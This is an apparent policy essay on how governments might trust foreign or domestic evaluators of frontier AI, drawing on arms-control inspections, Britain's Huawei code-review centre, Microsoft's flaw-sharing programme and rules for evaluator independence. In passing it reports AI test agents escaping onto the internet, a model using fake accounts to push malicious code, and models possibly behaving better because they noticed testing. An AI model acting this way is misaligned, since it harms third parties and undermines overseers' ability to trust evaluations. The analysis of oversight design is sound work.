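A machine can also check a weapon on the inspectors' behalf. Radiation measurements of a nuclear warhead can reveal details of its design, so inspectors cannot read the detector themselves. The UK government (2010) describes an "information barrier" that Britain and Norway worked on. The device takes the measurement, compares it with criteria set beforehand and displays only a pass or a fail. The host needs to know that the device does not leak design details, and the inspectors need to know that the host has not rigged it.

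Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a serious dispute over chemical weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used the convention's challenge inspections. The United States spent years accusing Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser requested an inspection. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but the fact that none has taken place is not evidence either way.

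### American intelligence and the UN inspectors in Iraq

Nationality rules do not address whom an inspector actually works for. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few specialists of its own, so governments lent it most of its inspectors and usually kept paying them. It also needed intelligence from governments. The United States, for example, flew a spy plane over Iraq for UNSCOM.

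Iraq complained that UNSCOM's American inspectors were spies and expelled them in November 1997. UNSCOM pulled out most of its other inspectors too, because it would not let Iraq choose their nationalities. The Americans went back about a week later, after Russia mediated.

In December 1998 UNSCOM left Iraq just before American and British air strikes. A few weeks later *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. UNSCOM had wanted some of this eavesdropping, to learn how Iraq moved weapons and documents out of the inspectors' way. But the same conversations could show how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him, which greatly interested Washington but didn't help with disarmament. In March 1999 the *Post* reported that American technicians had also hidden antennas in the commission's video-monitoring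 equipment to pick up Iraqi military communications, apparently without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The American government maintained that it had been helping UNSCOM do its job.

The reports confirmed part of what Iraq had been saying for years, and they strengthened the case of Russia and other governments that wanted a new inspectorate. They also made it easier for critics of UNSCOM's conduct to dismiss its accurate findings. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

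UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. The UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's Swedish chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return. The reform changed who employed and paid the inspectors and where their information went, but Americans could still work for UNMOVIC.

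Because of the new arrangement, UNMOVIC lost some of UNSCOM's most experienced people, and critics in Washington doubted that it would be tough enough. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until the American-led invasion in March 2003 and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. Searches after the invasion largely confirmed this. UNMOVIC's independence did not convince the American government, which had already made up its mind.

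AISI resembles UNSCOM more than UNMOVIC, because its staff work for a government with close intelligence ties to the United States. There is no public evidence that AISI has misused its access. Still, a Chinese company asked to admit British or American government testers could cite Iraq as a reason to refuse, and an American company could refuse Chinese testers on the same grounds. Choosing testers from a third country would help only if they had no obligations to any intelligence service.

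### Inspectors in data centres

Proposals for AI treaties often concentrate on computer chips, because inspectors can find and count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale AI training. It would put declared clusters of AI chips under continuous on-site verification, probably through a mix of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and controls built into the chips. If the treaty's technical body could not be confident about how the chips were being used, their owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors or some other approved method would then confirm that they stayed off. An inspector can check that chips are off without seeing secrets or knowing much about AI.

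The draft treaty suggests that sensitive facilities might have more automated checks and allow foreign inspectors less physical access. Its precedents for permanent inspection include the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance, American nuclear plants, which have two resident inspectors each, and American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without government inspectors present. The American examples show that an industry can work under constant inspection, but their inspectors work for the US government, so the examples don't show that a government would accept foreign ones.

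*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a lighter kind of inspection. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. The paper notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rely more on human inspectors. They concede that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspection can often replace them.

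The comparison with arms control has critics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that weapons treaties depend on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Researchers are trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

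Both sides can be right because they are addressing different questions. Counting chips and monitoring their use could help show that a country had kept to a ban on large training runs. It could not show whether a finished model would help someone build a weapon, which is the kind of question frontier evaluators have to answer. The critics' point is strongest for that kind of judgement and weaker for tests of ability, on which American and Japanese testers have come close to agreeing. But unlike measurements of a missile's length, the results of these tests can depend on how the tester runs them. Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 was far too low because of software settings.

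*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes part of its framework from the IAEA, which checks that a state's declaration is correct and that it leaves nothing out. Pre-release testing does only the first. AISI can confirm what a company says about the model it hands over, but the test reveals nothing about a stronger model the company has kept to itself. Open Nuclear Network reports that the test ban treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions. By contrast, a satellite may spot a large data centre but cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

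### What an evaluator could carry away

An inspector who measured a missile could not have built a copy from the few numbers he took home, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Even without the weights, an evaluator may leave with dangerous knowledge, because a way around a model's safeguards can be described in a paragraph. Foreign governments sometimes ask software companies to show them source code, which carries some of the same risk.

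Some of the treaties' protections would work well for AI evaluations. The IAEA's model agreement allows a state to keep its most sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it and return to it later. An AI developer could similarly let evaluators test a model on its own computers, so the weights never leave. It could refuse to show some internal records but let the evaluators pick a random sample of the rest. If it withheld anything, it would have to give them another way to check its claim, and they could report how fully it had cooperated.

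Other protections would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. The chemical weapons rules allow a host to log off its computers, but AI inspectors would need to examine what is on them. An information barrier could show whether a model had passed a test with a fixed threshold, but it would be much less useful to an evaluator looking for unexpected behaviour, who has to read the model's answers and follow up on the odd ones. Running tests on the developer's machines could also reveal the questions to the developer.

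Secrecy about results is a harder problem. The IAEA may not share what it learns with anyone, apart from limited reporting to its own board and staff. New START inspectors could not disclose anything publicly without both governments' consent, even after they stopped being inspectors. Such secrecy suits a treaty whose members only need to satisfy each other. But a frontier evaluation usually has to inform the public and other governments too, and similar restrictions would give them less information than AISI already publishes.

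A direct copy of New START for AI would send Chinese testers to American companies and American testers to Chinese ones. Each government would get a report from people it trusted, which no British or Kenyan evaluator could give it. But the exchange would be uneven, because Americans can already test China's open-weight models without permission. The United States would gain mainly by seeing what Chinese companies had not released, while China would gain access to models that it cannot inspect at all today. China would therefore probably have to offer something else in return.

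## Foreign access to source code and software flaws

Software companies have already let foreigners see secrets much like those an AI evaluator would need. From 2010, British specialists on Huawei's payroll examined the Chinese telecoms company's source code. Their work shows how a government can get honest findings from people the developer pays. Microsoft gives security firms in many countries, including China, early notice of flaws in its products, and its experience shows how hard it is to trace a leak.

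### Who ran the Huawei centre

In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract for Huawei equipment. British security officials warned that China might exploit weaknesses in it to intercept or disrupt traffic. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for such weaknesses.

Huawei ran the centre and employed its 22 British staff. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee admitted in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that it had assumed GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was in charge. The committee called the arrangement self-policing and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff instead. GCHQ replied that Huawei's own employees could search the company's internal database of defects and press its engineers in China to fix them, which outside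 contractors had struggled to do. The committee accepted that this might improve Huawei's engineering, but saw no extra protection against deliberately planted weaknesses.

The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the prime minister's national security adviser, kept the centre's staff as Huawei employees. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone it did not employ. The review gave the government more control over almost everything else at the centre.

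| Function | Who controlled it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and employment | Huawei | Intelligence and Security Committee |
| Senior appointments | GCHQ, in consultation with Huawei | UK Government |
| Security clearance | The British government, at the level it requires for its own spies | HCSEC Oversight Board |
| Choice of products to test | The centre, network operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, which signed off the plan | HCSEC Oversight Board |
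| Oversight | A board with the NCSC's head as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy | HCSEC Oversight Board |
| Yearly audit of independence | Ernst & Young, at the British government's expense | HCSEC Oversight Board |

The auditors checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, staffing, purchasing, test plans or reports. They found only minor faults. In one year the centre had kept no proof that the NCSC had approved its test plan, and in the next Huawei had delivered some of the requested material late. The board had told the auditors not to judge the quality of the testing or whether the whole arrangement made sense, so the centre could pass the audit even if its testing missed serious flaws.

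### Matching the code to the equipment

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that software tools produce from source code in a process called a build. The centre therefore had to show that the source code it read had produced the binaries in British networks. In principle, it could build the product again in Banbury and compare the result with Huawei's binary, but this works only if the same source code reliably produces an equivalent binary.

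*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) found that Huawei's process did not meet that condition. Huawei had also been sending the centre only part of its source code. It had resent all of it by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more code than before. Engineers then tried to make the builds of four products repeatable and had succeeded with one. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

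A year later, no British operator had been able to install the one repeatable version, because it was incompatible with other software in their networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* traces the problem to Huawei's build systems, which contained leftovers from earlier jobs and included some tools that could turn the same source into different binaries. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings. More than eight years after opening, the centre still could not show that the code it examined was the code in use.

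The UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre could show that the company's code was poor. In 2018 it evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also given some unsafe functions the names of safe ones, so code could appear to follow the company's security rules while breaking them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

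Huawei (2019) responded that the board's report confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors" (hidden ways in), but the evidence does not establish this. The NCSC's opinion covered the defects the centre had found, and GCHQ had told Parliament years earlier that nobody could search more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. A deliberate backdoor can also look like an ordinary mistake.

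The matching problem later eased. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight builds. But each match was a special project, and the centre had to analyse separately the five versions of 5G base station software that Huawei had supplied to four British operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported further progress on matching in 2020 but no overall improvement in quality.

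Huawei paid the salaries of the people who made these harsh findings. In 2019 the centre found a flaw so serious that Huawei received full details only after a delay, to give Britain time to protect its networks. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors chosen and paid by the plants hid most of the pollution. The Huawei centre's staff depended on the British government for their clearances, and the senior ones for their appointments, which probably did much to offset Huawei's influence. It is less clear how Huawei compared with its competitors. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the centre may have allowed Britain to examine Huawei more closely than any other supplier.

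### Why Britain restricted Huawei

In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit it to 35% of the rest of their 5G and fast fibre networks. The July update of this advice (NCSC, 2020) gives five reasons for treating the company as high-risk: Huawei already had a large share of the British market, Chinese law could compel it to harm Britain, China carried out cyberattacks on British targets, American sanctions threatened Huawei's supplies, and Huawei's engineering was poor. The NCSC cited the board's 2018 and 2019 reports for the poor engineering.

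The January limits still allowed Huawei to supply 5G equipment. On 14 July the government banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Two months earlier, the United States had restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips. The NCSC said that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips or build them with new, untested tools, and that the centre might be unable to check the results. The centre's findings also mattered to this decision, because Huawei's record gave the NCSC little confidence that the company could manage a redesign safely.

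The sanctions therefore triggered the ban, and the centre's findings made the NCSC more pessimistic about the sanctions' effects. The oversight board had no part in the 2020 decisions, and the NCSC still considered the centre part of the best way to manage the risk. This account comes from the government, which was under American pressure to drop Huawei and so had some reason to prefer a technical explanation.

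The American sanctions also obstructed the British evaluators examining Huawei's products. Their centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the sanctions list, so Huawei risked breaking American law by sending the centre new equipment or designs. The NCSC began working with Huawei to move the centre into a separate company. American sanctions could also obstruct an AI evaluator if it or the developer relied on American chips, even if neither was American.

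### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security firms technical details of software flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches. Attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, so a few days' notice lets the firms prepare defences for customers who have not yet installed the patches. An attacker who got the same notice could exploit the flaws before the patches are released.

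In 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website soon after Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft publicly blamed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member of the programme, for breaking its confidentiality agreement and expelled it. After hackers attacked Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether Chinese members had leaked details. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed that they did.

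The evidence from 2025 is also circumstantial. That July, hackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro told Reuters that members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July, a day before it released its first fixes. The timing fits a leak, but a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, and the hackers could have found the flaws themselves.

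Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had tightened the programme anyway. Firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code, only a general written description when Microsoft released the fix. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so even an honest Chinese firm might be unable to keep Microsoft's information confidential.

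Microsoft's limit is a nationality rule based on what a firm's government can legally demand, which is a better guide to the risk of leaks than its employees' nationalities. The same reasoning would also count against Britain. Except in rare cases when Huawei was told later, the Huawei centre reported flaws simultaneously to Huawei and the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used these flaws to attack anyone, but a Chinese company would have as much reason to worry about this arrangement as Microsoft has to worry about China's reporting rule.

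### What could leak at each level of access

An AI evaluator might see more than either Huawei's examiners or Microsoft's partners, depending on its access to the model.

| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the version customers will get | How the model answers and what it refuses | Its unreleased abilities and ways around its safeguards |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model could do for a criminal who got past the refusals | Harmful answers, such as attack code, and logins to an unrestricted model |
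| Internals, without a copy of the weights | How the model processes a request, including some hidden triggers | Design secrets, private training data and ways to disable refusals |
| Weights | All of the above, plus how easily retraining removes the safeguards | The model itself |

Even the first two levels can be dangerous, because if a model is good at hacking, its answers may reveal unpatched flaws in widely used software. An evaluator would then hold the kind of information that Microsoft suspects its partners of leaking, without having seen any of the developer's secrets. The developer can cancel a stolen login or block a known way around its safeguards, but it cannot recall attack code that has leaked. Carelessness can cause the damage as easily as espionage, as when AISI's own test agents got out onto the internet.

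*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an intermediate level of access at which evaluators can run any analysis they like on a model, including its internals, while the weights stay with the developer. They could look for a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour, or suppress a concept inside the model and see whether its answers change. Some of these tests can also reconstruct pieces of the training data, so the results may be confidential.

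Stolen weights do the most lasting harm, because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. But weights are easier to guard than a short secret because they are so large. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. If the developer limited the evaluator's connection to one megabyte per second, copying the weights would take more than 11 days, which should leave time to notice.

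### Protections and what they cost

Tlaie and Farrell consider tests on the developer's premises the safest option, but they expect governments to resist admitting foreigners for fear of espionage. The developer could also see the evaluator's questions and slow the work by preparing the model late. Banbury was a compromise, a building in Britain that both British security officials and Huawei's headquarters approved for storing all of Huawei's source code. Doing the same with an American model would mean sending its weights abroad, which the US government could forbid.

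Wherever the tests take place, the evaluator has to know that it is testing the same model that customers use. This should be easier than it was for Huawei's software, because nobody has to rebuild anything. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator could compare the hash of the weights it tested with the hash of those serving customers. Someone trustworthy would still have to calculate the second hash on the developer's servers, and a match would not show whether the filters and instructions surrounding the model were the same.

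Security clearance reduces the risk from individual staff, but it lets a government decide who may evaluate. New recruits at the Huawei centre worked under escort for about six months while the government vetted them. Three failed in 2017 and one in 2018, after earlier screening had ruled out many applicants. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, after six resignations that year. The British government was clearing people to examine a foreign company's products, so it had no obvious reason to keep out tough critics of Huawei. If the American government cleared the evaluators of American models, it could reject foreigners without explanation, and it normally gives full clearances only to American citizens.

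A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The developer could put the model's weights in it, the evaluator could add its private test questions, and neither would see the other's material. In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect such secrets, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of weights. They judged that another approach, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, was far from ready. An enclave makes the evaluator depend on the company that designed the chip. If both sides have to approve every program before it runs, the evaluator will find it hard to follow up on a surprising answer.

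Cheaper controls have similar drawbacks. The developer can limit which queries an evaluator sends and how many, and keep a permanent log of them. The log helps to trace a leak, which Microsoft has found difficult to do, but the developer can also use it to see what the evaluator suspects. Confidentiality contracts let the developer sue after a leak, but a lawsuit would probably have little effect if a foreign government had ordered the disclosure. Tlaie and Farrell say that such contracts should not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

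Redaction keeps secrets out of the published report, and how much it reduces the evaluator's independence depends on who makes the final decision. Huawei could tell the oversight board that a passage was commercially sensitive. The board promised to take this into account as long as it could still report the risks to Britain, and GCHQ could settle any disagreement. All the members, including Huawei's, approved the 2018 and 2019 reports, which had no confidential annexes. OpenAI's outside assessors, by contrast, need the company's written approval before they publish. An evaluator that has to accept such a term can still insist on stating whether the redactions affect its conclusions, as METR did in its report on the risk of rogue agents.

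## Rules that could be written for frontier AI evaluators

The European Union and the United Nations already limit how many members of their AI panels can come from one country, and in international arbitration, someone who shares a party's nationality usually cannot preside. Standards for frontier AI evaluators deal mainly with money, access and publication. A new rule for evaluators could draw on both these standards and the nationality limits.

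### Quotas and neutral chairs

The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law on the makers of general-purpose models. The panel can issue a formal warning that a model poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can appoint a panel member to evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts. If enough qualified people apply, the panel must include one to three experts from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

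The quotas share out seats within Europe but do not separate experts from developers of the same nationality, so a French expert could evaluate a model made by the French company Mistral. The limit of three per country does not cover people from outside Europe, so in principle all 12 remaining seats could go to Americans. To protect independence, the regulation bars experts from working for an AI provider during their term or having a contract with one that could affect their judgement, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. A warning also needs a majority, or 31 votes on a full panel, so three compatriots could not issue one alone. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so there has been little time to see how these rules work in practice.

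The UN's panel summarises existing research and does not test models. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows no more than two of the panel's 40 members to share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) limited only nationality, which would have allowed three employees of one company to join if they had different nationalities. The final version limits both nationality and affiliation, the two ties that swayed reviewers in the studies of peer review.

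Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warns that the cap may exclude world-class experts. The Inquirer reports that the UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, but even with that many to choose from, a cap can still exclude a third American who is better than the remaining candidates. The cap also didn't win over the United States, even though it limited China to two members. An American official said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had not been open about how it chose the members.

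In international arbitration, private judges settle disputes between parties from different countries. Often each party picks one arbitrator and a third presides. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, when the Chamber's own court appoints the president, it normally has to choose someone who shares neither party's nationality. The other two arbitrators can come from the same countries as the parties that picked them. This lets each side keep someone it trusts, unlike cricket's rule that made both umpires neutral. A similar panel for AI might combine an American evaluator, one from a country that buys the model, and a chair from a third country who settles disagreements about what the results mean.

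### What AI standards ask of evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside assessments. The independence condition in the Forum's later open letter does not mention country.

Brundage and colleagues would start every frontier developer at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels and soon move the leading companies up to the second. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free from political influence, which comes close to a concern about governments, but the safeguards described here deal with money and careers.

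Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Qualified evaluators need expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect secrets. The code calls for appropriate access but doesn't define it, so a developer could give a foreign evaluator less access than a domestic one and still claim to comply.

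American companies have made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could use only American evaluators and still keep that pledge or follow the European code.

### Excluding domestic evaluators or adding a foreign one

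An exclusion rule would remove much of the available testing capacity because the work is so concentrated. Adan and colleagues cite field surveys which found that auditors lacked shared standards and tools and worked mostly in well-resourced places. For American models, the rule would bar METR, which in August 2026 reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, part of which it plans to spend on risk assessments and incident investigations. AISI would be left to do much of the testing, and the White House could stop most of it by blocking that one organisation.

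A narrower exclusion could follow the arbitration model. Domestic evaluators would still run tests, but none of them could make the final judgement on a disputed result. Evaluations would lose little expertise, and the rule would address the step that national loyalty could influence most, which is deciding how worrying a result is.

An inclusion rule excludes no evaluator and adds a second analysis of the evidence. The July incident in AISI's hacking tests shows why this can be useful. AISI published its own analysis of the models' behaviour on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better.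 Training might have improved the models, or they might have noticed that they were being tested, which would be much less reassuring. The disagreement became public because AISI had its own data and could publish without Anthropic. An independent American evaluator with the same freedom might also have disagreed, so the incident is stronger evidence for having a second evaluator than for having a foreign one.

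Each extra evaluator is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a substantial bill on public models. In May, other attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it called both near-misses. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and says that researchers working on an unreleased model refer to it only by a codename. An inclusion rule would need to require such precautions from the foreign evaluator before it received anything.

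### A foreign reviewer of domestic results

A foreign evaluator could review a domestic evaluator's methods, transcripts and conclusions instead of testing the model. This would need few people and no copy of the model. The reviewer could compare the work with the best-practice guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published in July. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests checking whether the evaluator has said whose use of the model the test represents. A test that imitates an ordinary customer gives little evidence of what a determined criminal could do.

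METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a reviewer can find without running a model. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR used the report and additional private material to judge that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A reviewer in another country could have judged the same argument from the same material.

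A reviewer cannot find a danger that nobody tested for, and depends on the domestic evaluator to hand over everything relevant. In the joint tests by national institutes, members who only read the model's answers could confirm that the answers were scored correctly, but not that the tests were run properly. Letting the reviewer order a few repeat tests, without telling the evaluator in advance which ones, would partly solve these problems.

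A foreign reviewer would be most useful where a company has kept evidence from the public. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. A foreign reviewer with access to the private evidence could tell readers whether it supports the verdict. Readers would still have to trust someone's judgement, but they would no longer depend on a single organisation in the developer's country.

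### Rules on payment, shares, assignment and publication

The remaining design ignores nationality and regulates the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to adopt parts of it voluntarily.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

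METR wrote its critical review of 20 October under an older and weaker arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

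Two weeks later METR published findings based on much deeper access, but readers saw less of the evidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

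METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. The narrower power to redact, used in November, thus removed more than the veto in October, which removed nothing. A rule that bans vetoes but leaves redaction to the developer could produce many reports that lack most of their best evidence.

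The deeper access was still valuable because it revealed two points that the public could not have learned from Anthropic's own summary. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

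OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR now works inside both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public learns about both.

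Both companies chose their own evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that accountants with ties this close would probably have to step aside. The peer-review evidence gives the objection some support, since reviewers were lenient even towards co-authors of their co-authors. METR's recent reports were not lenient, but nobody knows what evaluators without such ties would have written. It would help if an outside body assigned evaluators, or if a rule barred people from evaluating their friends. METR's donors could fund either measure domestically.

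Payment needs a similar separation. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would break the financial link between a company and its evaluator, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so someone else should decide who gets the money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting and distributing the funds as separate problems. In Gujarat, researchers changed how auditors were paid and assigned and added back-checks and bonuses for accuracy, and the auditors became far more truthful.

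These rules do not address one of the sceptical foreigner's worries. Even if METR took no company money, held no shares and published everything it wrote, an American court could still order it to hand over records.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the designs might compare for different readers. Suppose one new model in five is unsafe, and safe models always pass the test. A reader believes there is a chance q that the evaluator is captured and passes everything. If it isn't captured, it misses a share m of the unsafe models. For this reader, the chance that an unsafe model passes is

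L = (1 − q)m + q

and the chance that a model is unsafe even though it passed is

R = 0.2L / (0.2L + 0.8).

The home evaluator has deep access and misses a fifth of the unsafe models, so m = 0.2. An ally puts the evaluator's chance of capture at 5%, which makes the probability that an unsafe model passes L = 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.24. Of 1,000 models, all 800 safe ones pass and so do 48 of the 200 unsafe ones. The risk that a model that passed is unsafe is therefore 48 in 848, or 5.7%. A rival government puts the chance of capture at 50%, so it expects 120 unsafe models to pass, which raises the risk to 13.0%.

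A foreign evaluator has shallow access and misses half of the unsafe models (m = 0.5), but both readers put its chance of capture at only 5%, so the risk is 11.6% for each of them. Replacing the home evaluator with this one doubles the risk for the ally and barely reduces it for the rival. A reader would prefer the replacement only if they put the home evaluator's chance of capture above about 41%.

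If a model has to pass both evaluators and their errors are independent, the two values of L multiply. With the ally as the second evaluator, 0.24 × 0.525 = 0.126, so about 25 unsafe models pass and the risk falls to 3.1%. With the rival, the risk falls to 7.3%. Adding an evaluator is better than replacing the home evaluator because a second test can block more unsafe models without letting through any that the first one caught. A replacement lets through the unsafe models that only the home evaluator would have caught.

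The table compares these results with some variations.

| Arrangement | Risk left for an ally | Risk left for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Home evaluator alone | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Foreign evaluator alone | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Both, with independent errors | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| Home evaluator, plus a foreign reviewer who catches half of the unsafe models passed because of capture | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Home evaluator under strict rules that cut the rival's q to 0.2 | 5.7% | 8.3% |
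| Both, but one unsafe model in ten fools every evaluator | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Both, but captured together or not at all | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Both, but the home evaluator also gets only shallow access | 6.4% | 9.0% |

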